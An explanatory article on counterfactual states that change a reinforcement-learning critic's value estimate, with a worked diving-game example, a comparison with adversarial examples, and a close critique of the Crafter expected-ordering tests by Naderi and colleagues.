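# Counterfactual states that change a critic's value estimate

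## What a critic estimates and how a counterfactual state is defined

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to act in an environment such as a video game, a board game or a robot simulator. Many agents contain a critic, which is a neural network, or one output of a larger network, that takes in the current situation and returns a single number estimating the reward the agent will collect from then on. In programs that play Go or chess, this component is called a value network. A counterfactual state is a copy of a situation, edited as little as possible to change a chosen output of the agent. If that output is the critic's estimate, the edit shows something the estimate depends on, such as an extra stone, a missing enemy or an emptier fuel tank.

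### Rewards and values

A state is a description of the environment at one moment, and a policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a number set by the designers. For example, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gained 0.1 whenever its health rose and lost 0.1 whenever its health fell.

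Later rewards count for less. The designers pick a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and multiply each reward by γ once for every step of delay. In Crafter, with γ = 0.99, an agent that loses a health point at step 10 and regains it at step 30 lowers the discounted total of its rewards by about 0.017, although the undiscounted rewards of −0.1 and +0.1 cancel.

The true value of a state s under a policy π is the average discounted reward that the agent obtains from s when it follows π:

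v_π(s) = E_π[r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E_π is the average over all the ways a run under π can unfold. The optimal value v*(s) is the same average for the best possible policy. The critic's value estimate is V̂(s), which in most agents estimates v_π(s).

Take a smaller game. A diver is three strokes from a boat, and there is a shark in the water. With the rest of the scene fixed, two numbers describe the state: the gap between diver and shark, in squares, and the oxygen in the tank, from 0 (empty) to 1 (full). A diver with an empty tank can still hold a breath for a few strokes. Reaching the boat pays 1, drowning or meeting the shark pays −1, and either event ends the game. Every other step pays 0, and γ is 0.9. Suppose that from a gap of 4 and oxygen of 0.8 the policy reaches the boat on the third step in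 80% of runs and meets the shark on the third step in the other 20%. Then

v_π(s) = 0.9² × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1)) = 0.486.

If the best possible policy reaches the boat in 95% of runs, with the same timing, v*(s) is 0.729. A critic that returns 0.5 for this state is nearly right about this agent, with an error of 0.014, even though a better swimmer would earn much more. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) makes the same distinction, using V̂(s) − v_π(s), the "value estimate error", to measure the critic and v*(s) − v_π(s) to measure the policy. An edit that lowers V̂ may therefore also lower what this agent will earn, the most any agent could earn, or neither.

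### How a critic learns from visited states

The critic learns from recorded runs, without access to the true values. As the agent plays, the training program records the states it passes through and the rewards that follow. An optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to move V̂(s) towards a target based on what happened after s. In the simplest scheme, the target is the discounted reward that followed s in the recorded run. A run that reaches the boat on the third step gives a target of 0.81, and a run that ends with the shark gives −0.81. Over many runs, the squared error between V̂(s) and these targets is smallest when V̂(s) equals their average, which is again 0.486.

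Many algorithms compute a target after each step instead of waiting for the run to end. They observe the reward r and use r + γ·V̂(next state) as the target. If γ is 0.9, the reward is 0, and the critic returns 0.55 for the next state, the target for the present state is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. This speeds up learning, but the critic's errors about one state also affect its estimates for the states that lead there.

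Under both schemes the training signal comes only from states that some run visited. A policy's state distribution is how often each state occurs when that policy acts, and the most common states have the most influence on training. The network still returns a value for a state that never occurs, but that value depends on weights fitted to other states, so its error is an extrapolation error. Editing a state may therefore produce one that the critic was never trained on.

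Some agents learn the value of actions instead. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard distinction: the state value V is the expected return from s under the policy, and the action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and following the policy afterwards. V is one number per state and carries no ranking of the actions. Q supplies one number per action, so an agent can act by taking the action with the highest Q. Actor-critic methods such as A3C learn a policy and a state value jointly. The deep Q-network (DQN) learns only Q, through the update

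Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·(r + γ·max Q(next state, ·) − Q(s, a)),

where α is the learning rate. The maximum in the update means that Q-learning aims at the optimal values, while an actor-critic method aims at the values under the agent's current policy. For a DQN, the highest Q in a state serves as V̂(s). Researchers can still compare it with what the trained agent really earns, as Witty and colleagues do.

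### The search as an optimisation problem

Counterfactuals came to machine learning from philosophy. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker held that "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) traces the idea from their work to *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. There, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed explaining an automated decision by the smallest change to the input that would have altered it. In their example, a bank refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have granted it if the applicant had earned £45,000.

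Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, restate the Wachter method as a loss with two parts, one for missing the desired output and one for distance from the original. With the critic in place of the bank's model, and with a constraint added, the search for a counterfactual state s' becomes:

minimise d(s, s') + λ·(V̂(s') − τ)² over all s' in P

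Here d is a distance between states, τ is the target value, λ is the weight on missing that target, and P is the set of plausible states, those that meet a stated standard of realism. Three choices remain open, and each can change the answer.

The target can be a shift or a flip. For a shift, the researcher fixes the size of the change, say τ = V̂(s) − 0.2. For a flip, the researcher fixes a threshold, such as the line between winning and losing, and penalises only states on the wrong side of it. A flip suits games with two outcomes, where 0 is a meaningful threshold. In Crafter, where rewards accumulate over an episode, there is no obvious threshold, so a shift is the more natural target. A search for the smallest flip also tends to stop at the threshold, where a small error in the critic's estimate is enough to put the state on the wrong side.

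In board games and simulators, the obvious choice for the distance d is the number of edits, such as stones added, objects removed or attributes changed. For images, researchers often sum the differences between pixels, but this sum can be a poor measure of how much the game has changed. Moving a large sprite by one square changes hundreds of pixels, while removing a ball can change only four. To avoid this problem, a latent distance uses an encoder network to compress each state into a short vector, called its latent code, and defines d as the distance between two codes. The way the encoder arranges its codes determines whether a small distance between them corresponds to a change that looks small to a person.

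Without the constraint, the search can return a state that the game cannot produce. P may contain the legal states, the reachable ones, the likely ones or those that look real to people, and the methods for enforcing these standards differ considerably. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that in supervised learning the training data represent what is realistic, but a reinforcement learning agent has no ready-made data set of that kind, so somebody has to define the standard. Lewis faced a similar problem. Freiesleben reports that on Lewis's account close worlds must preserve the laws of nature but may differ in particular facts, and that Lewis admitted that similarity between worlds remained the weak spot of the theory. In the formula above, P corresponds to the laws and d counts the differences in particular facts.

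### A worked example

Let the critic of the diving game be

V̂ = 0.1·gap + 0.5·oxygen − 0.3.

At gap 4 and oxygen 0.8, the critic returns 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The target is 0, the boundary between a diver who will gain on average and one who will lose on average. Distance is straight-line (Euclidean).

For a linear function, the shortest path to a target runs along the vector of weights, here w = (0.1, 0.5). *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) gives the step in closed form, as it appears in DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking image classifiers. The step is the amount to remove divided by the squared length of w, multiplied by −w. The squared length is 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26, and 0.5 / 0.26 is 1.92, so the step is −0.19 in gap and −0.96 in oxygen. Oxygen moves five times as far as the gap because its weight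 is five times as large. The step ends at gap 3.81 and oxygen −0.16, which is impossible because a tank can't hold a negative amount of oxygen.

Constraining oxygen to lie between 0 and 1 changes both the gap and the oxygen level in the nearest answer. Resetting oxygen to 0 is not enough, since the critic still returns 0.08 at gap 3.81 and oxygen 0. The gap must also shrink until 0.1·gap = 0.3, so the nearest answer is gap 3 and oxygen 0. The distance from the original grows from 0.98 to 1.28. For this critic, the smallest change that takes the state from "likely to win" to "even odds" is to empty the tank and let the shark come one square closer.

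The penalty weight λ also affects how close the counterfactual state's value comes to the target. If the search minimises the formula with squared distance and no constraint, λ = 10 yields a state with V̂ = 0.14, and λ = 100 yields one with V̂ = 0.02. With a finite λ, the search always misses the target slightly to stay closer to the original state, so the usual procedure is to raise λ until the miss is small enough.

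Much more depends on the units. Nothing in the game changes if the tank's gauge runs from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, with the critic's weight rescaled to match. Yet the ranking of the candidates turns upside down:

| State with V̂ = 0 | Distance, oxygen from 0 to 1 | Distance, oxygen from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| gap 3, tank empty | 1.28 | 80.0 |
| gap 2, tank one-fifth full | 2.09 | 60.0 |
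| gap 1, tank two-fifths full | 3.03 | 40.1 |

On the second gauge, the nearest counterfactual has the shark next to the diver and the tank at 40%. A reader who saw only that answer would think the critic depends mostly on the shark. For tabular data, Wachter and colleagues suggested dividing each feature's absolute change by its median absolute deviation, which measures how widely the feature varies in the data, and then adding up the results. This removes the dependence on units and favours answers that change few features.

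Several counterfactual states can require equally small changes. If the target is V̂ = 0.2 and the size of a change is the number of features edited, lowering oxygen from 0.8 to 0.2 reaches the target in one edit, and so does bringing the shark from gap 4 to gap 1. With straight-line distance, a linear critic and a simple range for each feature, the nearest counterfactual is unique, but real critics are neither linear nor confined to two smooth features. Symmetry alone can produce ties. If there is one shark on each side at the same distance, moving either of them closer may lower V̂ by the same amount. Freiesleben calls the existence of several equally good explanations of one output the Rashomon effect. The responses he lists are to show several explanations or to select one by relevance or by a standard that the user sets, and he regards the matter as unsettled. A single counterfactual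 is evidence that V̂ depends on the features it changes, but not that V̂ ignores the others.

### Value counterfactuals and action counterfactuals

Most published work searches for states that change the policy's output rather than the critic's. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) define a counterfactual state as one that minimally changes the state s so that the policy chooses action a' instead of a. In their example from Space Invaders, removing one enemy changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". They note in a footnote that their method uses only the policy network and that they would like to apply similar ideas to the value network. When Gajcin and Dusparic widened the definition for reinforcement learning, they listed actions, plans and whole policies as outputs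 that a counterfactual might change, but not value estimates. Saulières sorts more than 250 papers by whether they explain the policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. Naderi and colleagues, who did edit states to change a critic's output, also note that earlier counterfactual work in the field had concentrated on the policy.

Findings about the agent's action do not carry over to its value estimate, or the reverse, because a counterfactual state can change one without changing the other. Suppose the diver can pass the shark on the left or the right, and the agent's action values are 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right. The agent goes left, and its value estimate is 0.5. If the scene is mirrored so that the shark is on the other side, the action values swap and the agent goes right, but its value estimate is still 0.5. The mirrored scene is therefore an action counterfactual with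 no value shift. If the shark instead stays where it was and the diver's tank is emptied, the action values fall to 0.1 for left and −0.1 for right. The agent still goes left, but its value estimate drops by four-fifths, to 0.1.

A Q-learning agent's choice of action and value estimate both come from the same Q-values. An actor-critic agent computes its action probabilities and value estimate through separate outputs, often separate networks, so an edit to the state may change one without changing the other. A study that reports only the change in action therefore does not measure the edit's effect on the critic.

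### Counterfactual states and adversarial examples

Since 2014, researchers in image recognition have looked for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier assign the wrong label. The altered pictures, called adversarial examples, often look identical to the originals. They are computed in the way described above, and there is a dispute over whether they differ from counterfactuals at all.

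Wachter and colleagues conceded that an adversarial example is "a counterfactual by a different name" but saw two differences in practice. Attacks use distances that spread tiny changes over many inputs, and the pictures they produce lie outside the space of real images, so they do not describe possible worlds. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both points. Against the first, they note that other researchers have fooled classifiers by changing a single pixel, and nobody finds the result explanatory. Against the second, they note that manipulated pictures still fool classifiers after someone prints them and photographs the print. They conclude that the procedures are formally equivalent and that the difference lies in what the inputs mean. People understand a change in income but have no words for a change in the brightness of a particular pixel.

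Pawelczyk and colleagues give some mathematical support for the equivalence. For models that are linear near the input, they bound the distance between the counterfactual found by the Wachter method and the adversarial examples found by two standard attacks. This distance is zero for certain settings. They also compare two methods that search a generator's latent space, one from the literature on counterfactual explanations and one from the literature on adversarial examples. The two methods have identical objectives if they use the same networks and the user allows every feature to change.

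Freiesleben agrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are found by the same search but argues that they differ. An adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual may be classified correctly or incorrectly. A classifier that is right about every input therefore has no adversarial examples, but it still has counterfactuals. For a picture of a 3, a search for the nearest picture with a different label will return one that resembles the 3 but really is a 9. A smaller difference, Freiesleben adds, is that a counterfactual must be the nearest input with another output, while an attacker can use any that is near enough.

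His argument also applies to critics, where it seems the more useful of the two positions because the correct answer can be measured. The equivalent of the true label is v_π(s'), which a researcher can estimate by starting the agent from s' many times and averaging the discounted rewards, a procedure known as a rollout. Suppose an edit takes V̂ from 0.5 to 0. If the agent now earns about 0 from the edited state, the new estimate reflects a real change in value. If it still earns 0.49, the edit is an adversarial example for the critic. Results in between are also possible, so the distinction is one of degree. A perfect critic, with V̂ equal to v_π everywhere, would still have many counterfactual states, but none of them would be adversarial.

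Applying the image literature's methods to critics raises two complications. First, people can see at a glance that a noisy picture of a 3 is still a 3, but they can't tell that way whether a Go position is still as good after a stone is added. Researchers therefore have to show that the true value is unchanged rather than assume it. Second, on Freiesleben's definition, an input counts as adversarial only if a correct answer for it exists. A screen of coloured static has no true value, because the game has no such state and no run can start from it, so the critic's estimate for it is neither right nor wrong.

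Browne and Swift's point still applies to a separate question, whether a person can understand the edit. A person can describe a change to "oxygen" in a sentence even when the critic is wrong about its effect, but can't interpret a diffuse change to the pixels even when it really changes the value.

The same search gives sensible answers about loans but mostly errors on images. Freiesleben's explanation is that training images fill only a tiny part of a vast image space, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies where the classifier had no training examples and extrapolates badly. Others disagree about the cause. One account he reports is that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the label in the training data but that people do not use. A critic that reads raw frames is similar to an image classifier, so an unconstrained pixel search on it should have the same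 problem.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

How far to trust V̂(s') depends on how the edited state s' relates to the agent's experience. Witty and colleagues divide an environment's states into three sets, using a small probability α as a cut-off. On-policy states are those the agent encounters with probability greater than α when it follows its own policy from a permitted starting state. A state is reachable if some policy encounters it with probability greater than α, and off-policy states are the reachable states that are not on-policy. The remaining states are unreachable, but they are still states of the game with well-defined rules for what happens next, so random arrangements of pixels do not belong to any of the three sets.

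Their example is a grid in which the agent starts from a fixed square and every action moves it one column to the right, either straight or diagonally up or down. The agent can never reach the upper left corner, but if placed there it could easily get to the goal, so the corner is a fair test of what it has learned. In the arcade game Amidar, which they use in their experiments, a board that starts with one extra line segment filled in is also unreachable but still a fair test.

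An agent passes on a set of states if its value estimates are close to the true values and the true values are close to the optimal ones. Passing on on-policy states shows repetition, passing on off-policy states shows interpolation, and passing on unreachable states shows extrapolation. The test on unreachable states is useful because an agent that only stores a table of values could visit every reachable state in training and score perfectly on the other two tests without generalising.

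The size of an edit does not reliably indicate which set the edited state belongs to. Suppose every diving game begins five strokes from the boat with a full tank, each stroke uses a tenth of the tank, and nothing refills it. A diver three strokes from the boat then has at most 0.8 in the tank. Raising oxygen from 0.8 to 0.9 therefore produces an unreachable state, even though the edit is small. The much larger edit of lowering it to 0 can produce a reachable state, because a diver who spends eight extra strokes swimming back and forth will arrive there with an empty tank. The answer to the worked search, gap 3 with an empty tank, would then be an off-policy state for any diver who heads straight for the boat. Whether the critic was ever trained on that state depends on how much earlier versions of the policy swam back and forth. Witty and colleagues warn that an evaluator without access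 to the training runs cannot tell which off-policy states the agent has already seen.

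## Changing one named feature of a simulated state

The simplest counterfactual states can be made without a search. Many simulators store a state as a list of named variables, such as the agent's health, the tools it carries and the terrain on each square. A researcher changes one variable, holds the rest fixed and runs the critic on both versions. The difference between the two outputs is the edit's effect on the value estimate. The optimisation described above instead looks for the smallest change that reaches a target. Because the researcher picks a named variable in advance, nobody has to work out afterwards what the altered state means.

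### From painted-out objects to edited game states

Some early versions of the method edited the picture on the screen instead of the stored variables. *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced object saliency maps for a deep Q-network that played Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The method paints over one object at a time in the background colour and recomputes the Q-value. A fall in the Q-value means the network counted the object as good for the agent, and a rise means it counted the object as bad. For the same game, *Explanation of Reinforcement Learning Model in Dynamic Multi-Agent System* (2020) added a prediction that can be checked against the network's output. Removing a pellet, a cherry or an edible ghost should lower the Q-value, and removing a dangerous ghost should raise it.

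An edit can also change an object's properties without removing the object. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), the edits turned friends into enemies, big objects into small ones and cities into forts, and changed hit points by 30%. The shift in the Q-values showed how sensitive the agent was to each property. Witty and colleagues, who wrote their own version of Amidar so they could edit its stored state, call the two kinds of edit "existential" and "parameterized". They favour changing a single component because states taken from another player's game differ in many ways at once, so an evaluator can't tell which difference made the agent fail. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) also edited stored game states, using a set of rewritten Atari games called ToyBox, to test claims that people had based on saliency maps, but it did not measure value estimates.

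### The expected-ordering test in Crafter

The most extensive use of this method on a critic is the Crafter study by Naderi and colleagues. They trained their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. All their edits aim to change the critic's value estimate V̂(s), not the agent's choice of action.

They used Craftax-Classic, a fast rewrite of Crafter for large training runs, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues released in *Craftax* (2024). In its symbolic mode, the networks receive 1,345 numbers instead of an image. These numbers describe the squares around the agent, nine across and seven down, and the agent's inventory, health, food, water and energy. Each square has one entry for every type of terrain, set to 1 for the type present and 0 for the others. A researcher can turn a diamond into stone by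 moving the 1 from the diamond entry to the stone entry, or take away a pickaxe by setting its inventory entry to 0.

The critic does not receive a list of the achievements the agent has already completed, each of which gives a reward only once. Hafner (2021), the designer of Crafter, explains in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* that the simulator keeps an achievement count that the agent is not allowed to observe. This agent also has no memory of earlier steps, so the critic has to estimate the remaining reward without a direct record of which rewards the agent has already collected.

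The expected-ordering test starts from recorded states that share some property, such as an agent standing in front of a diamond. For each state, a program produces several edited versions. The researcher uses the rules of the game to rank these versions from lowest to highest expected value, and then runs the critic on all of them. A state counts as a success only if the critic's values follow the predicted order, with no ties. The success rate is the fraction of states that succeed. In practice, most predictions cover only part of the order, such as which of four versions should have the highest value.

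Naderi and colleagues trained the agent for 100 billion steps and tested the network they had saved at 10 billion. They then recorded 10,000 new episodes (about 9.4 million steps) and took their test states from these. The agent completed most achievements in nearly every episode but collected a diamond in only 35% of them.

| Features edited | Predicted order | Sample | Success rate | Rate if the order were random |
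|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early and late inventories | Late inventory gives the lower value in both scenes | 10,000 pairs | 89.06% | 25% |
| Diamond, iron pickaxe | Highest of four when both are present | 3,483 states | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron, stone pickaxe | Highest of four when both are present | 6,567 states | 87.67% | 25% |
| Ripeness of a plant | Ripe above unripe | 1,883 states | 99.31% | 50% |
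| Water, thirst, health | Water adds most value when thirst is greatest and health low | 9,473 states | 82.25% | 23% |
| Cow, hunger, health | A cow adds most value when hunger is greatest and health low | 9,692 states | 83.24% | 23% |

The last column does not come from the study. It is calculated by assuming that the critic's values for the edited versions are independent random draws. Each of four versions then has the highest value a quarter of the time, and two separate inequalities both hold a quarter of the time. The water and food tests compare four differences and also require the largest to be positive. At least one of four random differences is positive with probability 15/16, and the predicted one is the largest in a quarter of those cases, so the chance of passing is 15/64, or about 23%.

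All six results are far above these rates, so chance cannot explain them. But a critic that has learned a few simple associations between objects and reward would also score above chance, and the tests differ in how well they rule out such a critic.

### Inventory as a record of progress

Naderi and colleagues ran the inventory test because the critic's value estimates were high at the start of an episode and fell towards zero as it went on. In one run they plot, the agent had completed almost everything except the diamond by step 300, and the value estimate then stayed low until the agent found one at step 610. To find out what the critic used to track progress, they took a state with an empty inventory and added wood, a wood pickaxe, stone and a stone pickaxe in turn. The value estimate generally fell, even though each item makes the agent more capable.

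The missing list of achievements explains this. In training, an agent that carried a stone pickaxe had already received the rewards for collecting wood and stone and for making both pickaxes, so a fuller inventory meant that less reward remained.

For the larger test, the researchers took two observations from each episode, one a fifth of the way through and the other four-fifths through. They swapped the 12 inventory entries between the two observations and left everything else unchanged, which gave four combinations of scene and inventory. A pair succeeded if the late inventory lowered the estimate in both scenes. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 88.45% to 89.67%. In 100 pairs the two inventories were identical, so success was impossible. Excluding those pairs raises the rate to 89.96%.

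This is good evidence that the critic's estimate depends heavily on the inventory. Naderi and colleagues also conclude that the critic has learned that the world contains a finite amount of reward, but a simpler explanation fits the result equally well. Full inventories preceded small returns in training, and a network fitted to average returns will reproduce that association even if it doesn't represent any limit on total reward.

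The predicted order also doesn't follow from the rules of the game. Suppose an agent one-fifth of the way through an episode is given an inventory typical of late play, including an iron pickaxe. If the simulator's record of achievements stays the same, the agent has lost no rewards and has gained the tool it needs to collect a diamond. The state's true value may well rise while the critic's estimate falls. The lower estimate is sensible for a network that sees only the inventory, because in ordinary play an iron pickaxe means that many rewards have already been collected. A success in this test therefore means that the critic follows the suspected shortcut, not that its estimate is right for the edited state.

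The swap may also create combinations that never occur in play. Hafner notes that tools stay in the inventory, so an agent deep in the mines at the end of an episode will seldom lack a pickaxe, and an agent in its first meadow will seldom have iron tools. The critic's output for such a scene could be an extrapolation error. Naderi and colleagues do not report how many of the swapped combinations also appear among their 9.4 million recorded steps, although this would be easy to count. The section on plausibility constraints below covers whether a state has to be reachable to serve as a probe.

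### Crossing an object with a tool

Suppose a researcher adds a diamond to a scene and the value estimate rises. The critic may give a higher estimate whenever a diamond is visible, because diamonds and rewards occurred together in training. Or it may do so only when the agent can mine the diamond, which in Crafter requires an iron pickaxe. A single edit can't distinguish between these possibilities.

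A crossed edit, which statisticians call a factorial design, can. The researcher varies the diamond and the pickaxe independently and evaluates all four combinations. The useful quantity is the interaction, which is the effect of the diamond with the pickaxe minus its effect without the pickaxe:

I = [V̂(diamond, pickaxe) − V̂(no diamond, pickaxe)] − [V̂(diamond, no pickaxe) − V̂(no diamond, no pickaxe)]

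If the critic adds up a separate contribution from each feature, I is zero. The linear critic of the diving game does this, so emptying the tank from 0.8 lowers its value estimate by 0.4 wherever the shark is. If the diamond raises the estimate only when the agent can mine it, I is positive.

In the diamond test, Naderi and colleagues used the state just before the first diamond collection in each episode, with the agent awake, facing the diamond and carrying an iron pickaxe. They excluded 21 of these 3,504 states because the agent also carried enough wood, stone, coal and iron to make another pickaxe, so removing the pickaxe would not have prevented it from collecting the diamond. They used four versions of each remaining state, with the pickaxe either kept or removed and all visible diamonds either kept or removed.

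They count a success when the combination of diamond and pickaxe has the highest value of the four, and this criterion is weaker than a positive interaction. The two critics below, with invented numbers, both pass:

| Critic | Neither | Pickaxe only | Diamond only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds separate contributions | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Values only a diamond it can mine | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

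The additive critic passes because the diamond and the pickaxe both raise its estimate. If the pickaxe lowered the estimate, as the inventory results suggest tools often do, the diamond without the pickaxe would get the highest estimate and the critic would fail. The 95.61% is therefore strong evidence against a simple critic that raises its estimate when a diamond is visible and lowers it for each item carried, but weaker evidence against additive critics in general. Naderi and colleagues already have the four values for every state, so they could settle whether the critic is additive by publishing the interactions.

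The iron test has the same design, with a stone pickaxe as the tool. The exclusion rule removed a third of the states (3,281 of 9,848) because the agent often carried the materials for another stone pickaxe. The inventory shortcut may partly explain the lower success rate. Removing a stone pickaxe makes it look as if the agent hasn't yet earned the reward for making one, which would raise the estimate and work against the predicted order. The researchers caution that the two tests use different sets of states.

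An agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, so the same reasoning predicts that the critic will give the highest value to stone and a wood pickaxe together. Naderi and colleagues report that it typically values that combination less than stone without the pickaxe. They treat this as a limitation of the method, arguing that stone is so common that targeted edits are hard to design. They may be right, since one more block of stone is worth little to an agent surrounded by it. But if a high success rate is evidence that the critic has learned a rule, the low rate for stone should be treated as evidence that it hasn't, at least until there is a better test.

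The ripe plant test has the highest success rate in the study but gives the least information about whether the critic has learned rules. It changes one tile from ripe to unripe without combining that change with any other, so a critic that only associates the look of a ripe plant with reward would pass every time. The researchers also note that an unripe plant may ripen later, so the comparison concerns whether the agent can eat the plant now, not the plant's total value.

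### Water and food when health is low

The test with the most factors measures whether the critic values a resource more when the agent needs it. In Crafter, as Hafner describes it, food, water and rest run down over time. When one of them reaches zero, the agent starts to lose health, and it dies when health reaches zero. Health returns once the agent is no longer hungry, thirsty or tired.

Naderi and colleagues chose states five steps before the agent drank, with water in view, and states five steps before it ate from a cow, with a cow in view. For each state they made eight versions, with health at 2 or 9, the water or food level at 0 or 9, and the resource present or absent. The advantage of having the resource in view is

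Δ(h, r) = V̂(health h, level r, resource present) − V̂(health h, level r, resource absent).

The prediction is that Δ(2, 0), the advantage for a weak agent with an empty reserve, is positive and larger than the other three. The researchers also report how often some of the separate parts of this prediction hold:

| Part of the prediction | Water | Cow |
|---|---|---|
| The resource raises the estimate when health is 2 and the level is 0 | 94.46% | 99.49% |
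| It raises it more at level 0 than at level 9, with health at 2 | 98.47% | 99.82% |
| It raises it more at health 2 than at health 9, with the level at 0 | 85.63% | 83.53% |

In the cow test, almost all the failures come from the comparison between low and full health. In the water test, that comparison fails in 14.37% of states and 17.75% fail overall, so at least about a fifth of the failures have another cause. The dependence on thirst and hunger is nearly universal, and it is a real conditional effect, because the same lake must produce a larger shift when the agent's water level is low.

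The rules support the health part of the prediction less than the researchers assume. Suppose an agent with water recovers fully, an agent without it dies of thirst, and each health point gained or lost changes the reward by 0.1. Starting at health 2, the first agent gains 0.7 and the second loses 0.2, a difference of 0.9. Starting at health 9, the first gains nothing and the second loses 0.9, again a difference of 0.9. Before discounting, then, health rewards alone do not make water worth more to a weak agent. Water is worth more to a weak agent because death is closer, which puts any remaining achievements at greater risk. When few achievements remain, there is little reason to expect the predicted difference, so some of the critic's failures may not be mistakes.

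The agent's own behaviour also complicates the ranking. It ended 69.0% of its episodes by walking into lava, which stops the game without a health penalty. In the step before, food, water or energy was at 2 or below in 99.2% of cases, and the critic's estimate was negative in 71.84%. The researchers' ranking fits a player that drinks to survive, but the critic estimates the reward this agent will get, and this agent often ends the episode when its reserves run low. A ranking based on the rules of a game is closer to the optimal value v* than to v_π, and the two can order the same states differently.

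The researchers also report "positive three-way interactions", meaning that thirst increases the value of water more at low health than at full health. They give no figure for this, and the success rate doesn't measure it. Suppose the four advantages were 0.5 for a weak and thirsty agent, 0.3 for a weak agent with a full reserve, 0.4 for a healthy and thirsty agent, and 0.1 for a healthy agent with a full reserve. The predicted order would hold, but thirst would add 0.2 at low health and 0.3 at full health, so the interaction would be negative.

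### What takes the place of a removed object

In Ms. Pac-Man, the background colour is a natural substitute for a pellet because it is what remains after the player eats one. The equivalent in Crafter is bare path, which remains after the agent mines a diamond or iron. Naderi and colleagues, however, replace the diamond or iron with stone. They acknowledge that stone is not completely neutral, since it blocks the way as the diamond did but the agent can mine it. The measured shift is the effect of having a diamond instead of stone, which could differ from the effect of having a diamond instead of bare path.

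The water test has a bigger problem because it replaces every visible water tile with grass. An agent can walk across grass, and zombies and cows live on it, so the edit removes both drinking water and a barrier, and adds ground from which enemies can approach. Deleting a cow changes much less because the terrain stays the same. This may partly explain why a cow raised the value estimate for a weak, hungry agent more consistently than water did for a weak, thirsty one.

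A researcher can deal with this by trying several replacements and checking that the order holds for all of them. A placebo edit also helps. If changing the diamond to stone lowers the estimate by 0.8 and changing an unimportant tile to stone lowers it by 0.02, the choice of stone explains little of the 0.8 drop.

In the diamond, iron and plant tests, the recorded state should always have the highest value, and only edited states should have lower values. A critic whose estimates tended to drop on unfamiliar inputs would therefore do well on these tests even if it had learned nothing about pickaxes. To rule this out, a researcher could start from recorded states in which an agent with an iron pickaxe faces plain stone, change the stone to a diamond and check whether the estimate rises. The inventory swap already avoids this problem, because the edited state should have the lower value in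 the early scene and the higher value in the late scene.

### From orderings to a "world model"

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains an implicit world model, by which they mean an internal grasp of how the environment works that lets it predict the future. The success rates are not enough to establish this, for several reasons.

All the rates come from a single training run with one random seed. The confidence intervals are narrow because the samples of states are large, but they describe only variation between states, and an agent trained with a different seed might rely on other features. The researchers trained a second agent, with a penalty of 2 for dying, which stopped walking into lava and completed more of the hardest achievements, but they report no ordering tests on it. They did repeat some of the tests on networks saved earlier in the first agent's training.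 The success rates were noisy before the agent had learned to collect the object in question and rose once it could, which suggests that the orderings come from experience rather than the network's design.

Ranking the states correctly also doesn't show that the differences between their values are the right size. An agent that faces its first diamond with an iron pickaxe in hand is one step away from a reward of 1. A critic that valued this state only 0.01 above the alternatives would pass the test but be badly wrong. Naderi and colleagues checked that the diamond result holds with a required margin of 0.00001, but that only excludes near-ties. They give an average difference only for the plant test, where it is 0.652. This is plausible, since the immediate reward for eating a first plant is 1. If the agent were certain to eat the unripe plant later, with nothing else different, a gap of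 0.652 would correspond to a wait of about 105 steps at γ = 0.99. The gap could equally reflect uncertainty about whether the plant will survive or whether the agent has already eaten one.

Running the agent from the edited states would help decide between such readings. Naderi and colleagues report no rollout from any edited state, although Craftax exposes the whole game state as a single object that a program can change and restart from. Witty and colleagues compared estimates with real returns in Amidar, and their agent always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states.

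Even exact values might not amount to a model of the environment. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with one goal, where a square d steps from the goal has an optimal value of γ^d. Squares at the same distance have the same value, so the values show whether a move brings the agent closer to the goal but not which square it lands on. Different rules can therefore produce identical values, a problem known as value equivalence.

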